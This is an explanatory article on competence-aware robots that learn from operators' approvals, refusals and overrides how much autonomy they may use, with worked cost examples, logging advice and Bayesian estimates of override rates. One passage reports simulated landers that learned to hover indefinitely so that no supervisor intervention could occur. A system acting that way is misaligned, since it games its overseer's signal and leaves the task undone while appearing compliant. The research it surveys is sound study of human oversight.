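# Learning a robot's competence model from human approvals, overrides and interventions

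## What the robot learns, and from whom

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defines semi-autonomous systems as those that can operate on their own under some conditions but may need a person to step in before they reach their goals. Examples include planetary rovers and self-driving cars with a test driver on board. Such a robot must choose both what to do next and how much to involve a person. The operator, who has authority over the robot, usually has views on how much it should involve people, and shows them by approving or refusing a proposed action, taking over, or leaving the robot alone. Researchers have developed methods for learning from these responses how much autonomy an operator will accept in different situations.

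A robot carrying packages across a university campus comes to a closed door. It can ask the operator for permission to open the door, open it while the operator watches, open it unsupervised, or hand the job over and wait for a person to do it. Doors vary in weight and in whether they push or pull, and operators differ in what they trust the robot to manage. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* and *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (both Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) simulate versions of this robot. Their planning framework, the competence-aware system, is the most fully worked-out account of how a robot can learn an operator's responses and plan around them.

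### Levels and signals

The robot's options at the door correspond to four levels of autonomy, each a rule for how far a person takes part in an action. Under *no autonomy*, the operator performs the action by hand or by remote control. Under *verified autonomy*, the robot must ask for and receive explicit approval before it starts. Under *supervised autonomy*, the robot acts while the operator watches, ready to take control. Under *unsupervised autonomy*, nobody has to watch. Designers can use other sets of levels. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, left out verified autonomy for a simulated car that has to pass a parked truck using the oncoming lane, because asking a driver to approve every move from second to second could itself be dangerous.

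The robot receives the operator's response as one of four feedback signals: approval, disapproval, override or no feedback. Approval may be a spoken "yes" or a tap on a touchscreen. An override occurs whenever the operator takes control while the robot is acting, which in a car means braking, accelerating or steering. Basich and colleagues preferred these simple tokens to numerical scores or full demonstrations because a robot can store them compactly and link them to the operator's intention with little ambiguity. The signals also require no extra effort from the operator, since they come from help the operator is already giving.

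Which signals can occur depends on the level, and the 2020 and 2022 versions of the framework differ slightly.

| Level of autonomy | At the door | Possible signals, 2020 | Possible signals, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | The operator opens it | None | No feedback |
| Verified | The robot asks first | Approval, disapproval | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervised | The robot opens it while the operator watches | Override, no feedback | Override, no feedback |
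| Unsupervised | The robot opens it alone | None | Override, no feedback |

The important difference is in the last row. In the 2020 version, unsupervised operation involved no person, so nobody could override the robot. The 2022 version allows for someone who happens to be there, such as a person sitting in the car, who may still grab the wheel. Basich and colleagues expect this to be rare, and they set its probability to zero in their own navigation simulation. Under the 2020 rules, a robot gets no more feedback from its operator once it works unsupervised. In the 2020 version of the car simulation, the car received no further information after it learned to get past the obstacle using only unsupervised actions.

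### Two profiles: what the operator will do, what the robot may do

The robot keeps two records. The *feedback profile* gives the probability of each operator signal for a given situation, action and level of autonomy. The robot has to learn these probabilities as it works. In the simulations, it starts by treating all possible signals as equally likely and revises its estimates as the operator responds. The *autonomy profile* lists the levels of autonomy the robot may currently use for each situation and action. On the simulated campus, the robot is initially limited to no autonomy or verified autonomy at a closed door, but it may work unsupervised on open ground from the start.

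In symbols, let *s* be the situation, *a* the action, *l* the level the robot has just been using and *l′* the level it now proposes to use. The feedback profile is written λ and the autonomy profile κ:

λ(σ | *s*, *l*, *a*, *l′*) = the probability that the operator gives signal σ

κ(*s*, *a*) = the set of levels the robot may use for action *a* in situation *s*

The previous level *l* appears in λ because an operator who has already been watching may understand better what the robot is doing, and so be less likely to override it. If the probability of approval under λ is 0.95 for a light door, but κ contains only no autonomy and verified autonomy, the robot must still ask for approval even though the operator will almost certainly give it.

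Errors in the two profiles have different remedies. If λ is wrong, the robot has made a bad forecast, and more responses will tend to correct it. κ changes only when someone with the authority to do so changes it, and the robot may not plan outside it even if its forecast is favourable. Some of its limits are fixed. For example, the law may forbid a car to drive itself in a school zone, or an ethical rule may forbid it to hand control to a drowsy driver. Other limits are tentative, and the robot can try to have them lifted, but it must get a person's permission before it tries a new level (gated exploration). An operator may insist on supervision because of black ice that the robot's sensors cannot detect, and Basich and colleagues consider it an advantage that the robot will respect such a limit without knowing the reason for it.

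A planner combines the two profiles. It starts from a standard stochastic shortest path problem, in which actions have costs and uncertain outcomes and the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. The framework attaches a level of autonomy to every action, so the planner chooses "open the door, supervised" instead of "open the door". The level determines what can happen next. If the robot asks and the operator approves, the robot tries to open the door; if the operator refuses, it stays where it is. If the robot acts under supervision and the operator overrides it, the outcome depends on what the operator does with the controls, which the robot also has to estimate. The probabilities of these branches come from λ, and κ rules out every plan that uses a forbidden level. The costs include the operator's time and effort as well as the robot's, which can change the route. The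 campus robot, for example, sometimes learns to go round a parking lot to avoid a crosswalk with poor visibility.

### Competence belongs to the robot and the operator together

In most of the technical literature competence measures performance, for instance how accurate a classifier is or which problems a program can solve. Basich and colleagues use the word differently. The competence of their system, for a given action in a given situation, is the least costly level of autonomy, supposing that the robot knew the operator's true pattern of responses:

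χ(*s*, *a*) = the level *l* that minimises *q*(*s*, (*a*, *l*); λᴴ)

Here λᴴ is the operator's true feedback profile, which λ estimates, and *q* is the expected total cost of taking the action at level *l* and then acting as well as possible afterwards. Competence in this sense is therefore a level, such as "supervised", rather than a score. The robot aims to act at its competence everywhere, and Basich and colleagues prove that it eventually will under certain conditions, including that the operator is reasonably consistent.

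In their 2022 navigation simulation, Basich and colleagues assigned a cost of 10 to the operator doing the job, 2 to the robot asking for approval and 1 to the operator supervising. A refusal added 3 and an override added 10. The same costs can be applied to the door, leaving out the cost of the action itself and assuming that the operator opens the door by hand after a refusal. If the operator objects one time in twenty at a light door, whether by refusing or by overriding, asking costs 2 + 0.05 × (3 + 10) = 2.65 on average and acting under supervision costs 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, compared with 10 for handing the job over. The robot's competence here is supervised autonomy, provided the operator would never leave it alone with a door. If the operator objects nineteen times in twenty at a heavy door, asking costs 14.35 on average and supervised action costs 10.5. Handing the job over at once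 then has the lowest cost, so the robot's competence at the heavy door is no autonomy.

The proviso about never leaving the robot alone is needed because the formula covers all levels, including unsupervised autonomy, where the operator rarely or never objects and doesn't have to watch. Taken literally, the formula would favour unsupervised autonomy wherever the robot's own model predicts success. The operator's limits must therefore enter separately, as κᴴ, the set of levels that the operator would ever allow. The convergence proofs assume that the robot's competence lies inside that set.

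Competence is usually the highest level in the set, but it doesn't have to be. An operator might approve 95 percent of requests at the light door but lose patience when watching and override half of the attempts. Supervised action would then have a cost of 6, compared with 2.65 for asking, so the robot should ask. In the 2020 campus simulation, the robot stopped using the intermediate levels. On a fixed delivery route, it asked for approval for 45.8 percent of its actions in the first run. By run 150, it handed 12.5 percent to the operator and did the rest unsupervised.

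Because λᴴ belongs to the operator, the definition describes the robot and operator together. If the same robot is given to an operator who believes that it cannot open doors at all, this operator objects at the light door as often as at the heavy one. The robot's competence at the light door then falls from supervised autonomy to no autonomy, although the robot has not changed. Basich and colleagues accept this, writing that the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". They chose the definition partly to avoid setting an arbitrary performance threshold for competence.

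An operator's acceptance of a robot does not always reflect its technical ability. An operator may override a robot that is doing well, for reasons that have little to do with its skill. In one of the 2022 examples, a self-driving car waits safely behind an obstruction while traffic queues behind it, and the person on board feels pressure from the queue and takes the wheel. The learned level is then lower than the robot's ability warrants. An operator may also accept a robot that is doing badly, out of ignorance or inattention, which makes the learned level too high. The signals alone do not show which has happened.

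Experiments with people suggest that this is a practical worry. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) tested several hypotheses based on the idea that people correct a robot according to how much they trust it, and found strong evidence for the inverse. It proposes that people hold a highly competent robot to a high standard and step in at any hint of a lapse, but let an incompetent one continue until it is plainly about to fail. If so, an override rate could make the better robot look worse. Overrides can also be mistakes. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices were about as confident in their interventions as experts (average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8), yet in some scenarios the novices' interventions produced worse results than the robot exploring by itself. Only seven novices and five experts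 gave ratings, so the confidence figures are rough.

Too much acceptance is the more dangerous error, and the framework rules it out by assumption. Basich and colleagues assume that the operator understands the robot well enough to stop it from attempting what it cannot do, and that the robot's own model is sound wherever it may act autonomously. They suggest training operators before deployment and giving them standard criteria for feedback. That seems sensible, but a high learned level is still only as good a sign of safety as the operator's knowledge. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe the aim for trust as appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. Approvals and overrides give the robot evidence about acceptance, but judging whether reliance is appropriate requires other evidence, such as a record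 of how often the door actually opened.

### Where the idea came from

The framework grew out of research on *adjustable autonomy*, the study of systems that vary their own independence and transfer decisions to people when that seems worthwhile. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes an early attempt to learn when to do so, using software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each assistant asked its user what to do and whether to make such decisions autonomously in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees, one for choosing the action and one for deciding whether to act alone. One assistant over-generalised from its examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another correctly applied a learned rule and postponed a meeting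 almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The trees did not explicitly account for the consequences of a wrong decision or a delay for other people, and the team replaced them with a planner that did. Competence-aware systems combine learning from users' answers with planning that accounts for consequences.

A second line of work concerned robots that ask for help. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, a robot that accompanied visitors around an office building. CoBot had no arms, so it asked people to open closed doors. It requested help whenever its estimated probability of success fell below a threshold, and for doors that probability was always zero. CoBot was estimating its own ability, whereas a competence-aware robot estimates how its operator will respond.

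Biswas later worked on the competence-aware system with Zilberstein and Basich of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They collaborated with Kyle Hollins Wray and Stefan Witwicki of the Alliance Innovation Lab Silicon Valley, a laboratory of the Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi group, which paid for part of the research. The University of Texas at Austin's *Introspective Autonomy* project page lists wheeled campus robots and a Nissan autonomous vehicle as test platforms, but the published learning curves come from simulations in which software replaced the human operator. The human data in the 2022 paper are a preliminary set of overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype car.

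## Recording operator responses as labels

Basich and colleagues build a data set in which each case consists of the situation, the action and the level of autonomy, and the operator's response is the label. These labels are rough because an override can come a few seconds after the behaviour that caused it, and an operator who does nothing may be content or may not be paying attention. How much the robot can learn later depends on what it records at the time and how its designers interpret each response.

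### The log entry

To estimate the feedback profile, the robot needs five items from each occasion: the features of the situation, the action, the level of autonomy it used, the level it had been using just before, and the signal. Three more items don't appear in the formula but are hard to do without. Times let a designer work out which behaviour provoked an override. The operator's identity shows whether two people apply different standards, and the software version separates responses before an update from responses after it. An invented week in the delivery robot's log might look like this:

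| Action began | Situation | Action | Previous level | Level | Signal | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:14:02 | Light push door, nobody near | Open door | Unsupervised | Verified | Approval, 09:14:06 | A | 3.1 |
| Mon 09:31:40 | Heavy pull door, nobody near | Open door | Unsupervised | Verified | Disapproval, 09:31:43 | A | 3.1 |
| Wed 10:05:11 | Light push door, nobody near | Open door | Supervised | Supervised | No feedback, action ended 10:05:29 | A | 3.1 |
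| Thu 10:22:50 | Light push door, person behind it | Open door | Supervised | Supervised | Override, 10:22:58 | B | 3.1 |
| Fri 13:40:07 | Crosswalk, clear view | Cross | Supervised | Supervised | Override, 13:40:08 | B | 3.2 |

The robot has to log a no-feedback entry itself whenever an action ends without a response from the operator. A log of operator responses alone would omit the actions the operator let continue without comment, and the override rate can't be computed without them.

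The situation column should record more features than the planner uses. Suppose the planner distinguishes doors only by their weight and by whether they push or pull. Wednesday's and Thursday's attempts then count as the same situation with opposite responses. The person behind the door or the change of operator may explain the difference, but a designer can check only if the robot recorded both. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich and colleagues have the robot search these unused features when the feedback seems inconsistent and add those that help predict the operator's response, which is possible only if the robot stored them.

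### What each signal is evidence of

An operator who approves a request is judging a plan before the robot acts. When operator A approved Monday's request to open a light door, the robot had not yet touched it. The approval is evidence of what A expected from the robot, not of whether the door opened, and it depends on how much information the request included. A may also change their mind once the robot starts moving, but the framework allows no override under verified autonomy. One solution is to log two entries, an approval under verified autonomy followed by an override under supervised autonomy. This fits the planner of Basich and colleagues, which already gives an approved action the same possible outcomes as a supervised action that nobody interrupts.

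A disapproval also concerns a plan, but it is less clear what the operator objects to. Operator A may believe that the robot can't open heavy doors, not want this door open now, or prefer to open it by hand. Because the robot doesn't carry out the plan, nobody finds out what would have happened. Asking the operator for the reason would clarify the objection but take more of the operator's time.

With an override, the operator judges behaviour under way and so has more information, such as the robot's speed or a person about to walk through the door. An override means that the behaviour should not continue. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that it does not specify what the robot should have done instead. An override also prevents the robot from recording what would have happened without it. On Thursday the robot may have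 been about to stop by itself, but operator B took over first. Nor does the label distinguish a light touch on the brake from an emergency stop. Basich and colleagues leave degrees of severity to future work, but in the meantime a robot can store the raw control input next to the label.

A lack of feedback is the hardest signal to interpret because its meaning depends on the robot's level of autonomy. Under no autonomy, it carries no information about the robot. Under unsupervised autonomy, it carries little, since there may be nobody present to object. Under supervised autonomy, it may mean acceptance if the operator was watching. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) argues that the choice not to intervene is useful feedback because it means the robot's actions were already good enough. This is reasonable when the operator is attentive and has a hand on the controls. Otherwise, the log should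 include some sign of attention, such as whether the operator had the robot's video feed open.

### A simple noise model

A level of autonomy is *acceptable* for a given situation and action if the operator would let the robot use it when paying full attention and seeing clearly what the robot is doing. The robot can't observe acceptability directly. The simplest model relating it to the operator's responses has two error rates. The false-alarm rate *f* is the probability that the operator objects to an acceptable level, and the miss rate *m* is the probability that the operator doesn't object to an unacceptable one.

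| Response | Probability if the level is acceptable | Probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval or override | *f* | 1 − *m* |
| Approval or no feedback | 1 − *f* | *m* |

Each level needs its own pair of rates, since operators make different mistakes when answering a question than when watching a robot. A signal's strength as evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities in its row. Suppose *f* is 0.05 and *m* is 0.3 under supervised autonomy. An override is then 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 times as likely if the level is unacceptable as if it is acceptable. No feedback is 0.95 / 0.3, or about 3.2, times as likely if the level is acceptable as if it is unacceptable, so one override outweighs two runs without feedback.

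Now suppose the operator looks at the screen only half the time, and never overrides while looking away. Both override probabilities halve, to 0.35 and 0.025. The ratio for an override is still 14, so an override is as informative as before. But the ratio for no feedback drops to 0.975 / 0.65 = 1.5, so silence loses most of its value as evidence. Similarly, if an operator under verified autonomy taps "yes" half the time without reading the request, approvals lose much of their weight, but refusals are as informative as before.

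An error rate is hard to interpret without a unit of time. If an operator has a 5 percent chance of making a needless override each second, the chance of at least one during a 20-second door opening is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A designer who applies a study's rate per time step to whole actions will badly underestimate the noise.

The robot can do much of its planning without this model, since an unjustified override delays a package as much as a justified one. The error rates matter when someone has to decide whether a level should be permitted, or whether a run of overrides indicates poor performance by the robot. Estimating them requires repeated responses to the same situation and is part of correcting for inconsistent feedback.

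### When people step in

The noise model leaves open what makes a level unacceptable to a person watching. In simulations, researchers have usually answered with a rule about the quality of the robot's current action. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, used a threshold:

P(step in) = β if *Q*(expert's action) > *Q*(robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

*Q* is a reference estimate of how well the task will go after a given action. The tolerance δ is how much worse than the expert's action the robot's may be before the supervisor objects, and β is a probability close to 1, such as 0.95. This is the same noise model as before, except that an action is unacceptable when the quality gap exceeds δ, and β sets the rate of both kinds of error. With β at 0.95, an override and silence are equally strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1 each. This gives silence a lot of weight,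 because it assumes the supervisor almost never misses an unacceptable action.

The robot in this method learns from the timing of takeovers. It receives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and uses reinforcement learning to avoid the penalty. When a simulated robotic hand had to turn a pen, software supervisors that followed the threshold rule brought it to an average score of 77.8, where 100 is a reference expert's score. Supervisors that stepped in at random brought it to 35.1, so the timing did carry information, at least when software chose it. With a person supervising, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100 percent success rate in about 20 minutes. The person's labels were evidently good enough for that task, but this doesn't establish that people follow the threshold rule, which Luo and colleagues say may not fully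 represent real behaviour.

Korkmaz and Bıyık replaced the threshold with a smooth curve and added two considerations. One is effort, since people put up with more when taking over is a nuisance. The other is that people usually have to decide before they see the robot's next move, so they go by what they expect it to do:

P(step in) = Φ(*Q*(person's own action) − *Q*(action the person expects from the robot) − *c*)

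Here *c* is the effort of stepping in and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The full model averages this probability over the actions the person might take. If the person's own action is better by 2 units and the effort is 1 unit, the probability of stepping in is Φ(1), or 84 percent. If the action is better by only half a unit, the probability is 31 percent. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter, where people are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. Under this model, silence only means that the expected improvement wasn't worth the effort. An operator who has to walk across the campus to reach the robot will leave it alone in many situations where one standing next to it would step in, so the log should record how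 the operator could have taken over.

Ten people aged 20 to 28 tested this model with a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box. They first watched the robot make three attempts before it was trained up. They could then take over whenever they liked, and did so at a rate of about 30 to 40 percent. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicted no intervention. It assumes that people can accurately predict what the robot will do. Three demonstrations may be enough for one block and one box, but an operator who meets the delivery robot at an unfamiliar door has less information on which to base a prediction.

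Both models assume that an operator's response depends only on the present moment. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with people and found it wrong. Eight participants, all familiar with remote control of robots, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers trained a reference model to estimate how good the arm's position and next action were. The arm's action, relative to the best available one, was about as good when people took over as at other moments. However, people took over after the arm had stopped making progress or had begun to lose it.

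The researchers then built a model that predicts an intervention when progress over the last *k* steps falls below a threshold. On held-out data, it caught 61 percent of the steps at which people were intervening, against 45 percent for a rule based on the quality of the current action. Only 17.5 percent of the steps it flagged were real interventions, compared with 11.4 percent for the action rule and 8.4 percent for random guessing. Stalled progress therefore predicts interventions better than a poor action does, but nobody can yet predict a particular override with much confidence. The study protocol may also have favoured this result, because participants were to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

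For the delivery robot, the finding suggests that an override at a door may have little to do with the last push. Operator B may have got tired of waiting. In that case, the override is a response to the whole attempt, and a record of progress, such as how far the door had opened each second, would help to explain it.

The participants' corrections were also often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, where chance would give 50 percent. After an average corrective action, the task would take 3.16 times as long to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions from separate, full demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the person moved the task further from completion. Taking over a partly finished task from a robot seems to be harder than doing it from the start.

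These figures do little harm to the feedback profile, which records whether the operator steps in, not how well. But they make an override weaker evidence of a fault in the robot. They also mean that the robot shouldn't assume the operator handles the controls well when it estimates what follows an override. The comparison of operators covers how much an operator's skill affects these conclusions.

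### Matching an override to the right moment

In Friday's entry, operator B overrode the robot one second after it began to cross the road. B may have objected to the crossing, or may have decided to step in while the robot was still rolling towards the kerb and needed a moment to reach the controls. In the second case, the label in the log is on the wrong action. This error is more likely when actions are short. Wednesday's door opening took 18 seconds, so an override delayed by a second or two would usually still have fallen within it. If a car makes a new decision every second, the same delay would put the label on a later decision.

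Operators also step in early, to prevent a failure they expect. On Thursday the robot may have been opening the door correctly, and B may have been thinking of the person on the other side. Operators sometimes step in late on purpose. Korkmaz and Bıyık mention people who wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before they take control, and acknowledge that their model leaves this out. Basich and colleagues note that feedback may be delayed and that handing over control can itself be complex, but they don't model either.

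The simplest remedy is a fixed look-back window, which assigns the override to whatever the robot was doing a set time before. Luo and colleagues use the shortest possible window, one step. Pronovost and colleagues tested this approach with slower supervisors by delaying simulated interventions by a fixed number of steps. Without a delay, robots trained by the RLIF method succeeded in 62 percent of attempts. With delays of 4 to 20 steps the rate was between 27 and 46 percent, and with a delay of 32 steps it was 1 percent. The margins of error are as large as 27 percentage points either way, so the results for 4 to 20 steps show no reliable trend, but the drop at 32 steps is clear. Because the delay was constant, a window of the right length would presumably have restored most of the lost performance. People's delays vary, however, and looking back can only make the labels less accurate when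 the operator acted in anticipation of a problem.

A designer can divide the blame for an override among several actions instead of assigning it all to one moment. For Friday's override, the crossing might receive 0.5 of the blame, the approach to the kerb 0.3, and whatever came before 0.2. Over many overrides, actions that cause trouble should receive more blame than those that merely happened close to it. This works only if the harmless actions also occur without trouble following. If the robot slows down before every crossing and at no other time, slowing down will keep receiving part of the blame.

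Reinforcement learning spreads blame for a takeover across earlier steps without anyone setting the shares. RLIF applies the penalty to a single step, but the algorithm values each step by the penalties that tend to follow it, so earlier steps that often lead to a takeover also lose value. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead gave a small bonus to the operator's corrective actions. When they let the bonus spread backwards, it also rewarded the robot's moves just before the takeover, which had made the operator step in, and performance fell as the bonus grew. They had to confine the bonus to the correction itself. A log for a competence model must also separate what the robot did before the override from what the operator did after it.

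When an operator responds to something they foresee, the label belongs to an event that hasn't happened, so it needs a different approach. The basic competence-aware system assumes that the operator reacts to the robot's current situation and action. The last part of Basich's 2023 thesis, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, relaxes this assumption and models feedback as a response to what the operator infers the robot will do in the near future. Thursday's override would then count against pushing the door into a person, not against opening a light door. The approach suits experienced operators, who anticipate most. But the robot has to guess what the operator expected, and a wrong guess attaches the label to an event the operator didn't have in mind.

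A system can avoid some of the guessing by showing the operator the robot's plan, so that each label applies to a plan the operator could see. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that shows the next 1.5 seconds of a robot arm's intended motion, updated every half second. The operator holds a trigger to take over and releases it to hand back control. While the operator is in control, the system keeps showing what the robot would do. It records each of these plans as rejected, except the one on display when the operator releases the trigger, which it treats as accepted.

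With five correction episodes per condition, this system raised average success on real manipulation tasks to 70.3 percent with one type of robot controller and 76.9 percent with another. An established method in which the robot imitates the operator's corrections reached 44.0 and 57.8 percent. The gain comes from the training method as well as the preview, so it doesn't measure how accurate the labels were. An operator might also keep holding the trigger for convenience after the displayed plan becomes acceptable.

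The delivery robot can get the same benefit more simply, because under verified autonomy it describes its plan and waits, which leaves little doubt about what the operator is approving or refusing. Labels from verified autonomy should therefore have the most accurate timing, and a designer could use them to check the labels from supervised autonomy. Assigning each override to the whole action is probably good enough at doors, but short actions such as stepping off a kerb need one of the other remedies. In either case, the log should keep the raw times so that a designer who finds that the window was too short can reassign the old labels.

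### What a lack of interventions leaves open

Even when an attentive operator times every intervention perfectly, a record with no interventions can be very weak evidence of competence. Pronovost and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor steps in only when it descends too fast near the ground. A lander that touches down gently avoids all interventions, and so does one that never approaches the ground. RLIF, which learns only to avoid interventions, produced landers that stayed in the air.

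Their analysis defines φ(*s*, *a*) as the probability that the supervisor steps in when the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*. The intervention rate of a policy, or way of behaving, is the average of φ over the situations and actions it leads to. Among the policies that share the lowest possible rate, the analysis compares how well the best and the worst do the task. The smaller the difference, the more informative the supervisor. If the supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, only one policy has the lowest rate, so avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task well. A supervisor who objects only to a single bad action in a single situation leaves a very large set of policies with the lowest rate, and most of them are useless for the task.

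A competence-aware robot is less likely to end up like the lander, because its planner has a goal to reach and gains nothing by waiting at a door forever. But the labels are still ambiguous. An operator who is strict at the crosswalk and relaxed in the corridors gives the robot good evidence about crosswalks, but may say nothing in the corridors while the robot spends a minute at each door, scratches the paint or blocks the way. The log will record all of this as "no feedback".

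Pronovost and colleagues also varied how often the simulated supervisor made mistakes. Their method, which penalises the robot for departing from a policy it learned beforehand, still succeeded in 95 percent of attempts when the supervisor missed 99 percent of the moments that called for an intervention, while the RLIF method's success rate fell from 66 to 20 percent. False alarms did more damage to their method, reducing its success rate to 61 percent when needless stops interrupted about 99 percent of otherwise successful runs. They explain that a miss only lowers the average penalty, whereas a false alarm ends the run, so the rest of it is never observed.

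The tolerance for misses may not carry over to human operators. The software missed at random, so every kind of bad behaviour still drew an objection now and then, but a person's misses tend to cluster. An operator who can't see the far side of a door will miss every collision there, and more runs won't add the missing overrides to the log. The robot needs another source of information, which in the simulations was the prior policy. For the delivery robot, the easiest source to add is a log column recording whether the door opened, how long it took, and whether the robot touched anything on the way.

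## Estimating the override rate by counting and by Bayesian updating

The robot must first sort its log into cells, each a combination of situation, action and level of autonomy, such as opening a light push door under supervision. Each attempt in that cell ends in an override or in no feedback, and the robot must estimate the override rate, the probability that the operator takes over. The same arithmetic applies to refusals under verified autonomy.

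### Counting

The simplest estimate is the share of trials that ended in an override:

override rate ≈ *k* / *n*

Here *k* is the number of overrides and *n* the number of trials in the cell, including those with no feedback. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose this estimate for machines that share control with a person. They count only the moments when the machine had control and had not asked to hand it over, since taking over on request is not an override. They also keep a separate count for each time step of a repeated task, because a person may watch a drone closely mid-descent and less closely near the end. The delivery robot's counts should likewise exclude attempts in which it asked for help partway.

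Anyone with the log can check an estimate made by counting, and counting requires no prior assumptions about the rate. Basich and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that if each response is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, the estimates for a cell converge to the operator's true probabilities. The proof relies on the law of large numbers, so the robot must keep receiving responses in that cell. A cell that stops receiving responses is "starved".

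Counting is unreliable when the robot has opened a door only three times. If the operator never overrode it, the estimated override rate is zero, which implies that the operator never will. But an operator who overrides 30 percent of attempts will let three in a row pass 34 percent of the time (0.7³).

Counting can also overestimate the override rate. If the operator overrides the very first attempt, the estimate is 1. With the costs used earlier for the door, 1 for supervision and 10 for an override, the next supervised attempt has an expected cost of 11, compared with 10 for handing the job over. A robot choosing between these two options will hand the door over from then on, so it will make no more attempts that could correct the estimate.

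### Adding a prior

A Bayesian estimate starts with a probability distribution over all possible override rates, the *prior*, and updates it with each response. For two possible signals the usual choice is a Beta distribution. Its parameters *a* and *b* act like imagined trials that the robot adds to the real ones, *a* with an override and *b* without:

Prior: Beta(*a*, *b*)

After *k* overrides in *n* trials: Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*)

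Posterior mean: (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Setting *a* = *b* = 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Its mean of 0.5 matches the robot's starting point in the simulations of Basich and colleagues.

The updated distribution, or *posterior*, also gives a one-sided 95 percent upper credible bound, the value *u* for which the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being lower, given the prior and the data. One override in ten trials turns the uniform prior into Beta(2, 10), with a mean of 2/12, or 0.167. The probability that the rate exceeds *u* is (1 − *u*)¹¹ + 11*u*(1 − *u*)¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when *u* is about 0.36.

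| Overrides and trials | Counting | Posterior mean, uniform prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.36 |
| 10 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.108 | 0.16 |

Suppose a designer permits more autonomy wherever the override rate is below 0.15, one of two thresholds that Basich and colleagues used in their 2022 simulations (the other was 0.05). A cell with one override in ten trials passes on the counted rate, 0.10, but fails on both the posterior mean and the upper bound. According to the posterior, the probability that the true rate is below 0.15 is only 51 percent, so a designer who relied on the counted rate would permit more autonomy despite a nearly even chance that the true rate is too high. Ten overrides in a hundred trials give the same counted rate and a much lower upper bound, but that bound is still slightly above 0.15.

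The mean is appropriate for the planner, which compares expected costs, and a rough estimate is often enough. For example, raising the override rate from 0.10 to 0.167 raises the expected cost of a supervised attempt at the door from 2 to 2.67, still far below the 10 for handing over. A designer deciding whether the operator may stop watching has more reason to use the upper bound, because the danger is that the true rate is much higher than the estimate.

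A Bayesian method can still give an estimate of zero. In the patent application *Introspective Competence Modeling for AV Decision Making*, Basich, Wray and colleagues (2021) suggest using a maximum a posteriori estimate, the single most probable value, to predict what state a car will end up in after a person takes over. They add that in practice this may mean simply counting. With a uniform prior, the most probable override rate is *k*/*n*, so three trials without an override again give zero.

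The Beta distribution is enough as long as each level of autonomy has two possible signals. A designer who wants to tell an override by braking from one by steering needs the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to any number of outcomes. It has one parameter *a*ᵢ for each outcome, and the robot adds the observed count *k*ᵢ to it:

Posterior mean for outcome *i* = (*a*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ) / (sum of all *a*ᵢ + *n*)

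Suppose that nine of the ten trials ended without feedback, one in braking and none in steering. With every parameter set to 1, the means are 10/13, 2/13 and 1/13. The total override rate is 3/13, or 0.23, whereas the earlier estimate from the same data was 0.167. The estimate is higher because two of the three outcomes are now overrides, so the prior assigns them two-thirds of the probability. Setting the parameters to 1 for no feedback and ½ for each kind of override brings the total back to 0.167.

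### How many trials without an override are enough?

After *n* trials without an override, the uniform prior becomes Beta(1, *n* + 1), and the probability that the true rate exceeds *u* is (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁺¹. The upper bound is below *u* once this probability is under 0.05, which requires

*n* + 1 > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *u*)

For a threshold of 0.15 the right-hand side is 18.4, so the robot needs 18 trials. For a threshold of 0.05 it is 58.4, so the robot needs 58. Every override lengthens the wait:

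| Overrides so far | Total trials for a bound below 0.15 | Total trials for a bound below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 58 |
| 1 | 29 | 92 |
| 2 | 39 | 123 |

These totals include every trial in the cell. If a robot ignored its earlier overrides and waited for 18 trials in a row without one, it would eventually get such a run with almost any operator. With an operator who overrides one attempt in five, this would take about 270 attempts on average.

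A trial also has to be a whole attempt. If the software logged every second as a separate trial, Wednesday's 18-second door opening in the invented log would alone bring the bound below 0.15. But the bound would apply to each second, not to the whole opening, and 18 consecutive seconds at one door with one operator are far from being 18 independent trials.

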